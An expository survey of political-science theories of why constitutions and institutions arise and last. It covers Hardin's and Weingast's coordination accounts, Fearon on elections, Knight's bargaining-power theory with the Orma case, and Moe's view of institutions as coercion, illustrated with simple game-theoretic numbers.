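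This works for two clans that know each other. In a city of a million people, a victim usually does not know who robbed him and cannot retaliate, so Barry is right that large societies need someone to enforce the law. A tax evader gains even if everybody else keeps paying, and he will probably stop only when an official catches him. Hardin's automatic costs are therefore a much better explanation of why people keep to the rules about who governs than of why they obey ordinary laws. But tax officials can do their job only because they expect judges and police to back them, which is also coordination. Barry's argument is about why people need a government, and Hardin's is about what keeps a particular one in place.

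### Room for reform

Andrew Sabl, an American political theorist, thinks deliberate reform is less hopeless than it can look if everyone has to move at once. In *Crown and Charter* (2012), part of a study of Hume, he calls some conventions fundamental, meaning that the usual methods of politics can alter them only over generations or centuries. This leaves open the possibility that people can change other conventions much sooner. In a later essay on Hardin, Sabl argues that Hardin's theory allows for constant institutional progress, and that Hardin did too little to show this.

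Leadership is one source of change. People facing a coordination problem will follow someone they expect the others to follow, so such a person can move many people at once.

Sabl also distinguishes two situations that writers tend to lump together as coordination. Suppose a constitution W would give A and B four each. Both prefer it to X, and the only risk to either is moving alone. B would move if it thought A's chance of moving was above 33 per cent, and A would move if it put B's chance above 43 per cent. Sabl calls this an assurance problem. A public announcement and a fixed date might solve it. Moving from X to Y is much harder because A would lose by it, and reassurance will not persuade A to move. People then need some authority to settle the matter, and they may well quarrel about who has it.

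People can also withdraw their acquiescence from one part of a system. Sabl's example is South Los Angeles in the 1980s, where many residents came to regard the police as a particularly well-organised gang. They did not try to found a new city government, and they went on using the roads and schools. Distrust like this seriously harms the wider community and risks unrest, so it can give a government reason to reform long before anyone attempts a revolution.

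Reformers still need something definite to coordinate on. Sabl cites the political scientist Dennis Chong, who argues that the American civil rights movement declined after the mid-1960s partly because, having won civil and political rights, it was left with economic and social goals that were vague and gave its supporters no clear stopping point.

Sabl's case is strong for reforms like W, and many useful reforms are probably like W. It is weaker for reforms like Y, because an authority that can make A accept a loss is exercising power over A, regardless of how it affects people's expectations.

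### Evidence that would count against Hardin

Hardin called his view a causal thesis, not a definition of a constitution. Galligan and Versteeg, however, treat its core as a definition of success, in which a successful constitution is one with a capable government and a population that acquiesces. No event could refute the view on that reading. Hardin also admitted to Buarque and Lattman-Weltman that acquiescence is very difficult to measure. Still, the causal version has some implications that could turn out to be false.

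Hardin's account implies that a constitution's survival depends more on expectations than on approval. An unpopular constitution should survive for as long as people expect each other to follow it. It may fall quickly after a public event changes those expectations, even if nobody has changed their mind about the rules. A constitution that grew steadily weaker as its popularity fell, without any such event, would be evidence against Hardin.

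On Hardin's theory, how the founders made the constitution should also matter little. Galligan and Versteeg cite cases that support this. France's Fifth Republic and postwar Japan got working systems with little or no popular participation, while Eritrea involved its people widely and did not. But they also cite research that links public involvement to longer-lasting constitutions and less violence, though they warn that the link may not be causal. If it is, taking part gives people a reason to keep the rules, one that Hardin's theory neither needs nor predicts.

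Hardin's account can also be tested against the age at which constitutions are replaced. Countries replace many constitutions within twenty years, which is odd if replacing them is so hard. Hardin can reply that conventions take time to form, so young constitutions are fragile. If so, the risk of replacement should fall as a constitution gets older. If a country could replace a fifty-year-old constitution as easily as a five-year-old one, it would be hard to believe that any convention had formed around it.

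A defender of the theory could also explain away any constitution's failure by saying that the country's main groups were never able to coordinate. The only protection against this is to identify such countries beforehand. Hardin did something like this in 2012, when he said that separating religion from government, easy in the United States, would be very hard or even impossible in Egypt. That December, Egyptian voters approved a constitution that an Islamist president had hurried through, and the following July the army removed him and suspended it. Hardin had judged Egypt well, although someone who explains constitutions by power would also expect a coup.

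The two views would be easier to tell apart if one side grew stronger while expectations stayed the same. Suppose B grows richer and better armed, so that its breakdown value rises from 0 to 1.5. It would still lose by walking away from X, which gives it 2. It would now move to Y if it thought the chance of A moving was above 25 per cent, down from 40 per cent before. But if X has lasted ten years, B puts that chance at about 8 per cent. So Hardin should expect X to stay unchanged, while someone who explains constitutions by bargaining power should expect B to demand and get better terms.

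## How constitutions help citizens act together against a ruler

Hardin's theory leaves open why a constitution has one set of rules and not another. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, also treats constitutions as coordination, but among citizens who have to defend their rights against the government. These citizens need to know when to act, and some rules make this much clearer than others.

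### A ruler and two groups

The economists Cason and Mui (2012) put numbers on Weingast's game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. A ruler governs groups A and B and can rob either or both. Each group he robs loses 6, of which he gets 3 and the rest is destroyed. If he robs only one group, he can give the other 1 of his 3 to keep it on his side. The robbery fails only if both groups resist, and resisting costs a group something whether or not it works.

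Suppose also that each group has 8 when the ruler leaves it alone, and that resisting costs 1. If he robs A and shares with B, the groups end up with these amounts:

| | B goes along | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes along** | A has 2, B has 9 | A has 2, B has 8 |
| **A resists** | A has 1, B has 9 | A has 7, B has 7 |

Whatever A does, B is better off going along with the ruler. A knows this, so it does not waste 1 on resisting alone. The ruler ends up 2 better off, B 1 better off and A 6 worse off, although the two groups could have stopped him by giving up 1 each.

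If the ruler robs both groups, each gets 2 if neither resists and 7 if both do, while a group that resists alone gets 1. Both resisting and neither resisting are equilibria. Sabl calls this an assurance problem. It is a mild one because a group should resist if it thinks the chance of the other joining is above one in six. Robbing both would bring the ruler 6 instead of 2, but it gives the groups a shared reason to resist, so a cautious ruler robs only one.

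When the players meet only once and none of them chooses at random, the game has three equilibria: the ruler robs both groups and neither resists, he robs only A, or he robs only B. Respecting both groups is not an equilibrium, even though it is the only outcome in which nobody destroys anything.

### Why B might defend A

B may have reason to help A if the groups expect to face the ruler year after year. Helping A leaves B with 7 this year instead of 9, a loss of 2. If B goes along with the ruler, A may refuse to help B later, and the ruler can then rob both of them. B would then get 2 instead of 8 in every later year. If each year has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, as it did for the two clans, B can expect nine more years and would lose 54 in all. On these numbers, B should defend A as long as the chance of another year is above one in four.

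Fearon (2006) explains this equilibrium in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*. B cannot trust the ruler to keep favouring it, because he has no reason to once A stops coming to B's aid. The groups need not share values or want the same policies, as long as both understand that each will resist when the ruler wrongs the other.

Weingast, in a passage quoted by Econlib, gives an American example. In 1798 the governing Federalist party made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the government, and prosecutors used the law against opposition newspapers. James Madison and Thomas Jefferson thought the Constitution had failed. But in 1800 enough Federalist voters agreed with Jefferson that their own side was abusing its powers, and they helped vote out President John Adams. These voters were in B's position and sided with A. They also had other complaints against Adams, including new taxes, so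 it is hard to know how many voted to defend the other side's rights.

Repetition does not guarantee this result. If B expects the ruler to go on robbing A and paying B its share, B gets 9 every year and has no reason to resist. The ruler can strengthen that expectation by threatening to make B the victim if it sides with A. Cason and Mui point out that Weingast considers how repetition helps the two groups but not how it helps the ruler.

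### Why the limit has to be clear

In the game, everyone can see a robbery and agrees that it is one, but real disputes are rarely so clear. Suppose the ruler puts a special tax on the kind of land that A owns. A thinks this is robbery, while many people in B think A used to pay too little. Even those in B who would defend A against a real robbery do not know whether to act now, and A does not know whether to count on them.

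If a constitution forbids collecting a tax without a vote of the assembly, B's members do not have to decide whether a tax is fair. They can see whether there was a vote, and they know that A can see it too. If the ruler expects both groups to resist a tax without a vote, he will hold the vote, so the limit is self-enforcing.

Two constitutions that divide power in the same way may differ in how well they hold, because violations of one are easier to recognize. The limits also have to protect enough people. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* describes a condition for stability, the limit condition, that Weingast worked out with Sonia Mittal. People who fear that the government threatens their property or safety will often support unconstitutional action against it, so a lasting constitution must reduce what they stand to lose when their opponents govern.

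This partly answers the charge that the coordination account is empty, but the account still does not determine where citizens will set the limits on the ruler. The groups may agree that they need a clear limit on taxes but disagree about who sits in the assembly. Weingast thought that citizens would find such differences hard to resolve without some central direction. In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) adds that constitutions often come out of crises, and gives England's Glorious Revolution as an example. This fits his theory, since a crisis can put the same proposal in front of everyone at once.

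### What people do in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had people play the game on computers in groups of one leader and two "responders". Some groups played once and others played repeatedly. Repetition reduced divide and conquer by about the same amount whether or not the players knew when the game would end, but leaders still chose it at least half the time. Leaders also targeted responders who had earlier taken a share and resisted anyway, as a ruler who wanted to keep B loyal would.

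In another version, the experimenters reshuffled the responders' labels every round so that the leader could not tell who had resisted. Responders who received a share were then significantly more likely to side with the victim, which is good evidence that fear of the leader had deterred them before.

Divide and conquer fell substantially when responders could privately signal to each other whether they meant to resist, even among groups already playing repeatedly. The signal from the responder who was receiving a share mattered most, and responders' stated intentions were a better guide for coordinating than their past actions. A signal in a single game reduced the abuse at least as much as repetition without signals.

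That last result is surprising if people care only about their own payoffs. In a single game, B would gain by going along with the leader whatever it had promised, so A should ignore the promise. Cason and Mui's explanation is that some people will pay to stop a leader from behaving badly, and a signal lets the victim find out whether the other responder is one of them. Cason and Mui later replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of abuse and resistance, which makes it a little easier to apply the results to politics.

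The experiments support Weingast's view that divide and conquer is hard to defeat, but give less support to repetition as the remedy. They do not test constitutions directly, because the responders had no written limit and did not have to argue over what counted as abuse. The results suggest why a ruler might fear a free press more than citizens' memory of past abuses.

### Ordeshook's wider claim

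Five years before Weingast's article, the political scientist Peter Ordeshook had sided with Hardin against the contract theorists and treated constitutions as coordinating devices. Ordeshook thought this view strengthened the case for the separation of powers, a second legislative chamber, an executive veto and scheduled elections, all of which the political scientist William Riker had defended. He also thought federalism helped stabilise the American system.

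In later work Ordeshook called constitutions "equilibrium selection devices", meaning that they pick out one of several stable ways a society could run itself. He held that universal principles of constitutional design must exist, for rich and poor countries alike, even if nobody has yet discovered most of them. This goes well beyond Hardin, who thought there was no best constitution. The games give some reason to think that clear rules work better than vague ones everywhere, but no reason to prefer two legislative chambers to one.

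His most striking conclusion is that the American Civil War was a success for the Constitution. This has some merit, since the Union held its presidential election on schedule in 1864 and the Constitution was still in force after the war. But eleven states had stopped coordinating on it and came back because they lost the war, so superior force explains their return better than shared expectations do.

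### Elections as a signal

Weingast assumes that everyone can see what the ruler does to everyone else. Fearon first keeps this assumption in a version of the game with many citizens. Each year the ruler divides, say, 100 units and keeps whatever he does not hand out. If enough citizens rebel, he loses office for good.

If the ruler values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, keeping 10 a year is worth 100 to him in total, the same as he would get by taking everything now and losing office. So the citizens can make him hand over at most 90 a year. If he values each year at only half the one before, perhaps because he expects a rival to overthrow him, they can get at most 50 a year. But there is always another equilibrium, in which the ruler takes everything and nobody rebels because nobody expects anyone else to.

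Fearon then drops the assumption that everyone can see everything. In a country of millions, people know how the government treats them but know little about how it treats others. He proves that if other people cannot notice a lone protester, the citizens get nothing in any equilibrium without protests, because the ruler can cheat them one at a time and none of them can alert the rest.

An election on a known date helps citizens act together against a ruler. If he cancels it, everybody sees this and knows that everybody else has seen it, so they all know when to protest. If he holds it, the count combines what millions of voters privately know about him. If he loses and stays in office, everybody sees that too. The threat of rebellion makes the ruler hold elections, even though they help citizens decide whether to rebel.

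Elections also spare citizens some rebellions. When times are bad, people often cannot tell whether the ruler has stolen from them or has been unlucky. Without elections, they have to rebel whenever times are bad, because otherwise the ruler could steal without fear. If luck alone makes one year in ten bad and citizens lose 20 in each rebellion, they lose 2 a year on average this way. With elections, they can vote him out in a bad year instead, and he will go if he believes that they would otherwise rebel.

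Other theorists had explained elections as a way of sharing power between rivals. In Adam Przeworski's argument, as Fearon sketches it, each party compares its chances at the polls with its chances in a fight. If the rich control the army and would win nine fights in ten, and a fight would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, they will accept elections only if they expect to win at least 72 per cent of them. Fearon objects that a weighted coin would be a better way to share power than an election. This is a fair criticism of the argument as an explanation of why people vote, but Przeworski's point that the army's strength limits which elections are acceptable still stands.

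Fearon thinks elections are most vulnerable to gradual cheating. A ruler can ban one candidate, buy a television station, fill the electoral commission with supporters and pad the vote in a few districts, and no single step is a clear signal to protest. In 2006 he gave Vladimir Putin's Russia as an example. Election monitors can help by giving everyone the same information at once. Fearon cites a study by Susan Hyde of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which the incumbent received almost 6 per cent less of the first-round vote at monitored polling stations than at others. In Ukraine, monitors' reports of fraud set off the 2004–05 protests that removed the government's candidate.

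Fearon finds broader support in the years from 1989 to 1992, when the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half. Of the 31 countries that became democracies, 18 were outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Incomes and inequality do not change that fast in so many places, so he thinks it more likely that people saw protesters succeed in one country and expected their own neighbours to protest with them. He does not claim that his models explain this spread. The Soviet Union had also stopped propping up friendly governments, which weakened many rulers and made protest look more promising.

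### When the ruler needs nobody

These arguments all assume that the robbery fails if both groups resist, as in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. Suppose instead that the ruler's soldiers and money do not depend on either group, so the robbery succeeds anyway. If both resist, A has 1 and B has 8, and each would have had one more by not resisting. Neither will then resist, however clear the constitutional limit is and however many years they expect to live under it.

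Fearon shows that if a few groups, such as the army and the large landowners, can remove the ruler by themselves, an equilibrium exists in which they get a share and everyone else gets nothing. The fewer groups it takes, the more each can get. For example, a total of 90 gives three groups 30 each but ten groups only 9 each. Fearon thinks this resembles many dictatorships, including African states where a small group can seize power in a coup while most people live in the countryside, divided by ethnicity and unable to organise. The groups that can remove the ruler may well have clear rules among themselves, but their coordination protects only them.

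A ruler's dependence on supporters can also shrink over time. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) notes that a leader who is still fighting for power needs supporters who trust his promises, which gives him a reason to accept constitutional limits. Once he has beaten his rivals, he may no longer need broad support and is tempted to forget what he owes. Hume's sultan still had to keep his guards loyal because they could coordinate against him, but he would not face that threat if machines did their work.

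Japan came close to this position for a few years around 1946. No Japanese protest could have removed MacArthur. The constitution his staff wrote limited later Japanese governments rather than him, and those governments needed votes, taxes and officials who would carry out their orders.

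## Institutions as the result of unequal bargaining power: Jack Knight

Hardin and Weingast say little about why A's constitution wins over B's. Aydinonat and Ylikoski (2021), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, find a similar gap in theories that treat institutions as stable solutions to coordination problems. These theories usually assume that everyone has the same resources and beliefs. In one prominent version, people follow a public signal, such as a coin toss that a third party announces, but the theory does not explain where the signal comes from.

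In *Institutions and Social Conflict*, Jack Knight (1992) argues that institutions are a by-product of conflicts over who gets what, in which some people have more power than others. He counts everything from family customs to constitutions as institutions.

Suppose a landlord makes his tenants pay rent in advance to protect his income. If other landlords do the same, advance payment becomes the rule in the district. The rule may save everyone many arguments, but the landlords did not adopt it for that purpose.

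Knight accepts that without institutions people would lose most of what they gain from acting together. But he argues that several different rules would each provide such gains, so the gains cannot explain which rule a society has. *Rational choice institutionalism* (2016) quotes his conclusion that "social efficiency cannot provide the substantive content of institutional rules". People who care about their own share will not propose a rule that shrinks it, even if the rule would make the total larger. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Institutions* (1992), the chapter that sets out his own theory, Knight says that rival theories often admit these conflicts of interest but concentrate on the mechanisms that turn selfish actions into shared benefits. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, counts Knight as an ally in bringing power into the theory of institutions.

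### Who can afford to fail

Suppose that A would get 1.5 if the two groups failed to agree on constitution X or Y, while B would still get nothing. A should then insist on X if it thinks there is a better than 25 per cent chance that B will give way, while B should insist on Y only if it thinks there is a better than 40 per cent chance that A will.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting where such bargaining ends. Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments*, admire how he reduced very different situations to the outcomes the parties could agree on and what each gets if they fail to agree. For each possible agreement, the rule calculates how much each side would gain compared with no deal and multiplies the two gains. The parties should settle on the agreement with the largest product. An agreement that leaves one side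 barely better off than no deal does badly, because one of the gains is close to zero.

| A's breakdown value | Product of gains under X | Product of gains under Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

With equal breakdown values, the rule favours neither constitution. If the groups were willing to toss a coin, a fair toss would be worth 2.5 to each, and the product would be 6.25, higher than under either constitution outright. As A's breakdown value rises, the probability of X under the rule rises too. At 0.5, X should be chosen with probability three-quarters, and from 1 upwards A gets X for certain.

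Money is easier to divide than constitutions, so it shows the size of the advantage more clearly. Suppose A and B have 10 units of revenue to share. If neither would get anything alone, the product of their gains is largest when each takes 5. If A would get 4 alone and B nothing, the product is largest when A takes 7 and B takes 3. Each then gains 3, for a product of 9. An equal split would give only 5, because A would gain 1 and B would gain 5.

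When the parties bargain over money and are indifferent to risk, the rule gives each side its breakdown value plus half of what remains. A and B therefore gain the same amount by agreeing, and A's larger share comes entirely from its higher breakdown value. Buchanan's two people split the savings from disarmament in the same way, ending up with 15 and 7.

Being poor can also hurt B by making it less willing to risk getting nothing. If B needs its first few units so badly that it values 9 units only three times as much as 1, the rule gives it only about 3.3 of the 10 units, even when both breakdown values are 0.

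A's share depends on the difference between the two breakdown values. If A would get 4 without an agreement and B would get 2, A's share is 6. A can raise it to 7 either by adding 2 to its own breakdown value or by reducing B's to zero. Bowles and Chen point out that bargainers therefore have a reason to divert resources from production into improving their own position or damaging the other side's. Because this reduces production, the winner may get a larger share of a smaller total.

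Nash's rule assumes that the parties bargain, but a much stronger side may prefer to fight. In Schaller and Skaperdas's model, two sides first arm themselves and then either fight over a prize or divide it under the threat of a fight. When they are about equally strong, both prefer to divide it. A much stronger side can do better by fighting, because its chance of winning is greater than the share it would get by bargaining, and because the two sides arm less before a very uneven fight. The experiments Schaller and Skaperdas review give mixed support for the general idea that inequality leads to conflict. One found no such effect, and another found it only when the players negotiated the division themselves. If A could get more than 3 alone, it would have no reason to share a government with B on either set of terms.

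### How one side's terms become everyone's rule

Knight sees formal institutions as resting on informal conventions, which usually grow out of many separate dealings between people in similar positions. A few leaders, by contrast, may settle a constitution in a single set of talks.

Suppose a rich herder and a poor one meet at a water hole, and each wants his cattle to drink first. Going first is worth 3 and going second is worth 2. If they quarrel, neither herd drinks there, but the rich man has a well at home worth 1.5 to him. Each at first thinks the other is equally likely to insist or give way, so both insist and they quarrel.

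Other herders hear of the quarrel. When another rich herder meets another poor one, each puts the chance that the other will give way at one in three, by the same rule of thumb that B used to guess what A would do. That is still above the 25 per cent the rich man needs to insist but below the 40 per cent the poor man needs, so the rich man insists again and the poor man waits. From then on, each meeting confirms what everybody expects. If no herder had a well at home, both would have backed down at the second meeting, and neither side would have had the advantage.

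The rule that rich men's cattle drink first is now a convention in Hardin's sense, and poor herders follow it because waiting is better than quarrelling. Knight and Hardin therefore largely agree about what keeps the rule in force, but they disagree about how it arose. For Hardin, an accident could have started it, while Knight expects one institution after another to favour the people with better alternatives.

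Ensminger and Knight (1997), in *Changing Social Norms*, tested this idea on the Orma, a people of north-eastern Kenya who live mainly by their livestock. Ensminger, an anthropologist, had spent 43 months among them. The Orma traditionally grazed their cattle on common land. In the early 1960s the elders of a settled village called Wayu reserved a small area around it for the villagers' animals in the wet season, so that some grass would remain for the dry months. They gradually enlarged the area and lengthened the closed period. By 1985 they had barred outsiders from all grazing within a day's walk of the village throughout the year.

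This hurt the nomads. They could gain access by settling, but that would cut their milk yields by at least half, and they would have to send some of their children to school and contribute to village fund-raising. At first the elders enforced the limits themselves, and the nomads almost always moved on when asked. By the mid-1980s the local chief, a civil servant, was using his police to detain and fine trespassers. Ensminger and Knight attribute this change to a lack of consensus, since the nomads and some of their friends in the village rejected the restrictions. With police enforcement, the settled families no longer had to use threats or favours to get these people to agree. The state also had a reason to help, because settled people are easier to administer.

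In Knight's theory, formal rules differ from customs because the strong can use the state to enforce a rule that some people would otherwise ignore. But the Orma case does not show that wealth decided the rule. The settled Orma included more of the rich families, but by 1987 they were also about two-thirds of the population, so majority voting might have produced the same rule.

The theory of formal rules also fits ordinary laws better than constitutions. The chief could call on police whose authority did not depend on the grazing rule, but a constitution has no outside police to enforce it. If A gets X into a constitution by insisting on it, X lasts only as long as A is strong enough to defend it or enough people expect it.

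An outside threat later weakened the objectors further. Somali herders, some with machine guns, moved onto Orma land in large numbers, and in 1994 the people of the area asked the government to recognise a cooperative ranch that would exclude non-members. Many who had opposed the earlier restrictions supported the ranch because the alternative was now grazing land open to everyone. Their breakdown value had fallen, so they accepted terms close to those the settled elite had wanted all along.

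### Why the losers are not bought out

Many economists would expect wasteful institutions to disappear. One argument is that competition removes them, as groups with better rules crowd out the others. Ensminger and Knight reply that competition does this only to the extent that there are many competitors, people know the alternatives, and agreements are easy to make and enforce. These conditions may hold for the shops in a town, but they hardly hold for states.

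A second argument starts with the economist Ronald Coase, who held that people who can bargain without cost will agree on the most productive arrangement and then share the proceeds. The political Coase theorem applies this to government. *The Political Coase Theorem* explains that people facing no such costs should agree on efficient policies however unequal their bargaining power. The strong would take more of the gains but have no reason to block them.

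Busch and Muthoo (2025), in *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, explain why the strong may block efficient institutions. Their example is a poor village in which a few landlords own most of the land and also supply the jobs and loans. Small farms tend to produce more than large ones, so dividing the land would raise total output. But it would also make the villagers less dependent on the landlords.

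With invented numbers, suppose the land now yields 10 a year and the landlord gets 6 of it. Jobs and loans are worth another 10, and he gets 7 of that because his breakdown value there is 4 and the villagers' is 0. Reform would raise the land's yield to 14 and give each side half. It would also make the breakdown values equal, so the two sides would share the gains from jobs and loans equally.

| | Landlord | Villagers | Total |
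|---|---|---|---|
| Before reform | 6 + 7 = 13 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 20 |
| After reform | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 24 |

The landlord would lose 1, so he refuses. The villagers would gain 5, so they could pay him 2 a year and leave everybody better off. But once they own their land, he cannot make them keep paying. They are also too poor to pay him a large sum in advance, and nobody will lend it to them. So the old arrangement survives even though everyone knows a better one exists.

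Busch and Muthoo find that reform is more likely when bargaining power is less unequal. If the landlord's breakdown value over jobs and loans had been only 1, he would have received 5.5 from them, and the reform would have raised his total income from 11.5 to 12. They also find that reform is more likely when the gain from it is large. If small farms yielded 18, the landlord would get 14 after the reform and should accept it.

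The example also helps show why Knight's theory needs institutions as well as power. The landlord's power over wages comes partly from the rules about land, so once the strong have obtained a rule, it can give them more to bargain with the next time. If institutions only passed on the power that people already had, it would be simpler to explain everything by power alone.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson apply the problem of promises to political power, most fully in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). Suppose the rich govern and the poor can threaten a revolution only in a crisis, say one year in five. A revolution would bring the poor 3 a year. In the crisis the rich offer them 5 a year to stay at home, but in the four quiet years the rich would have no reason to pay, so the offer is worth only 1 a year on average. If the rich can offer nothing better,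 the poor should revolt. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem, because they can then set taxes themselves in the quiet years too.

The same difficulty explains why citizens often cannot buy out a bad ruler. They might gladly offer him a large pension to leave, but he would then depend on his successors to pay it. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that rulers may block changes that would make their country richer if those changes threaten their hold on power.

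*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of this reasoning. Participants reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some of them could make commitments and even when using those commitments required a transfer of political power. The experiment supports the claim that commitment matters, though people playing for small sums have less to fear from a broken promise than a ruler does.

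If a bad rule lasts only because nobody wants to move first, as in Hardin's theory, setting a date for everyone to change might be enough to end it. A date would not help the villagers, because the landlord would refuse on any date. If a bad rule survives repeated chances to change it together, and ends when the two sides become more equal, that is evidence for Knight's theory.

### Measuring power before the result

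Ensminger and Knight measure bargaining power by ownership of resources to avoid circular reasoning. If we infer that A was stronger because it got X, we cannot then explain that it got X because it was stronger. No outcome could disprove that explanation, so it explains nothing. People with more wealth have better alternatives and can more easily survive their neighbours' disapproval, and a researcher can find out who owned more without knowing who won. For a constitution, the equivalent would be to compare each side's troops, revenue and foreign support before the talks began.

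Even this measure can mislead. Orma men traditionally paid for a bride in cattle, and Ensminger and Knight argue that the custom began because it let wealthy older men marry more women. In a published comment, the anthropologist Thomas Håkansson called this a chicken-and-egg question. In a herding society with such payments, a man grows rich partly by having more daughters than sons, so the custom may have made the old men wealthy. Håkansson's point weakens Ensminger and Knight's account of how the custom began, and their reply does not address it.

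They explain the decline of marriage payments more convincingly, because here the shift in power had an outside cause. Young men began to earn money from wages, trade and government jobs, which had nothing to do with marriage payments, and young women won support from the courts against forced marriages. The usual payment fell from between 12 and 16 cattle in the late 1970s to about four in the mid-1990s, and in 1994 four of the ten most recent marriages were elopements.

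Another commentator, the anthropologist Alice Schlegel, gave more weight to the growth of commercial herding and to Islam, which the Orma had adopted decades earlier. Some families were replacing payments to the bride's father with gifts to the bride, as Islamic law requires. Ensminger and Knight answer that the Koran is just as clear that daughters should inherit half as much as sons, yet the Orma had not begun to adopt that rule. They conclude that religion made people aware of new rules they could adopt, and that power determined which ones they did adopt. The comparison is telling, though it rests on two rules in one society.

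Schlegel and a third commentator, Anna Simons, also asked where the bargaining was if the powerful simply got their way. Ensminger and Knight replied that bargaining need not involve negotiation. They argued that even the strongest, who meet resistance and have to settle for less when they demand too much, can seldom take everything. Their definition of bargaining includes both haggling and war. The word adds little when defined this widely, and the testable claim is that rules reflect the distribution of resources.

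The weak can also organise, which a count of their resources may miss. In the division of 10 units, suppose B's members agree to refuse work and taxes if the talks fail, which would cut A's breakdown value from 4 to 2. The result moves from 7 and 3 to 6 and 4, though B's members started out no richer. Margaret Levi, a political scientist who also commented on the Orma study, gives the example of the American Civil War, when drafted men could pay a fee instead of serving. Congress had protected this privilege of people with property, but abolished it when draft riots crippled New York.

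Knight can treat organisation as one more source of bargaining power. But whether B's members can organise depends on whether each expects the others to join, which is the coordination problem Hardin and Weingast describe. So a theory of bargaining power for whole populations needs part of their account.

Levi's other case fits the theory less well. Twentieth-century democracies gradually began to tolerate conscientious objectors, people who refuse on principle to fight, although they were a small minority and many citizens resented them. Levi attributes this partly to officials realising that there were too few objectors to weaken the army. Churches and newspapers also helped the objectors' supporters. So the rule may have passed because it burdened the strong so little, and a theory about power cannot predict much in such cases.

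A further difficulty is that founders may not know which rule will favour them. Ensminger and Knight concede that their explanation fails when the effects of a rule are too unclear for people to choose between the alternatives, but they doubt this happens often. That seems reasonable for marriage payments, where a father knows how many cattle he stands to receive. But constitutions last longer and cover matters nobody can foresee, which is why Buchanan and Tullock thought that self-interested people might agree on one.

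If B's families have more children than A's, for instance, B may be the larger group in fifty years. Constitution X allots seats by population, so it would then favour B, and A's grandchildren would hold a minority of the seats under a rule that A used its strength to win.

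## Institutions as tools of coercion: Terry Moe

In Knight's theory, when A is strong enough to get constitution X, B still gets 2 and would have had nothing without an agreement. Moe thinks political institutions often leave the weaker side worse off than this. They can take away something people already had, and those people have to live with the result because they cannot leave.

Moe presented the argument in a paper at a Yale conference and published it in 1990 as "Political Institutions: The Neglected Side of the Story". According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, the neglected side is that politics lets some people lawfully impose arrangements that others would have refused. Moe returned to the subject in 2005 because he thought that theorists now mentioned power constantly but had not changed their theories.

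### Why walking away matters

Those theories came from the economics of the firm. Suppose an employer cannot tell good workers from bad ones. Half the applicants would produce 10 for him and half would produce 4, so he offers the average, 7. The good workers can earn 8 elsewhere, so they turn him down. Only workers who produce 4 remain, and the wage drops to 4. The political scientist Robert Bates (2014), in *The New Institutionalism*, describes this kind of failure and one remedy. The employer offers a better wage to anyone who gets through a trial period, during which he watches their work and can dismiss them. Only people confident of their ability accept.

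Economists argue that the trial period exists, takes the form it does and lasts because both sides gain from it. But Moe points out that this explanation depends on each side being free to refuse. A worker who signs presumably expects to gain, since he could have gone elsewhere.

Citizens cannot turn down a law. Whoever wins the vote decides for everybody, the police enforce the decision, and the losers can escape it only by emigrating. The winners therefore do not have to offer terms that the losers would accept. Moe adds that workers can be trapped too, for instance where one firm dominates, and that economists also view firms too favorably.

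### Who counts as a party

Moe's main example is the ordinary public agency. Suppose constitution X is in force and gives A a majority in parliament. A's legislators create an agency to build irrigation works. Everyone pays for it through taxes, but the water goes mostly to land that A's members own. A gains 6 a year and B loses 10.

Two agreements shape the agency. In the first, interest groups that want the water offer legislators campaign money and other support in exchange for a law. Murray Horn, whose theory Moe discusses, stresses that the groups will offer less if they expect a later parliament to undo the law, so the legislators design the agency to be hard for their successors to influence. The second agreement is between the legislators and the agency's staff, who know more about irrigation than the legislators do and may have their own ideas about it. The legislators therefore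 impose procedures and reporting requirements, but they cannot make these too unpleasant, because engineers can work elsewhere.

Moe calls the people in these two agreements insiders, and all of them expect to gain. B's members are outsiders, who must pay the tax anyway. Cooperation explains the agency if the analyst counts only the insiders, and power explains it if the analyst counts everyone the agency binds. Moe regards whom to count as the analyst's choice, with no true answer. The two explanations also depend on each other, since A's legislators and interest groups can tax B only because they cooperated, and the prospect of taxing B gave them a reason to cooperate.

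The line between insiders and outsiders is less clear in real cases. Wikisum also has notes on an earlier essay by Moe that discusses the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator. The unions could not be sure how long their allies would hold power, so they obtained provisions that would force the agency to act. Business opposed them but won a fragmented structure as part of a compromise. So business was partly an insider, and it used the compromise to make the agency less effective.

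Moe applies the same reasoning to constitutions. Przeworski describes rival groups agreeing to hold elections, but in Moe's view two groups strong enough to threaten each other impose their deal on everyone else, including people neither group represents. Those people may gain from elections, but the theory doesn't imply that they will. Moe similarly interprets the settlement after England's revolution of 1688 as terms that the winners had to force on the monarchy.

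### How the agency outlives its founders

Unlike a business partnership, which ends when the partners no longer find it worthwhile, a public agency can outlast the coalition that created it, because the law stays in force until somebody repeals it.

In the United States, repeal normally requires a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. Each of these is a veto point, a place where opponents can stop a change. If, some years later, each of the three has an even chance of favouring repeal, independently of the others, all three will favour it only one time in eight. If repeal needed only one chamber's approval, it would succeed half the time. The agency's defenders may be a minority who hold one veto point, or people who help it for reasons of their own, and they need not include any of its founders.

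Bates adds that agencies create some of their own defenders. Junior staff work for low pay in the hope of promotion and eventually become too old to start again elsewhere. Manufacturers may buy expensive equipment because a tariff protects them, and will then fight for the department that set the tariff.

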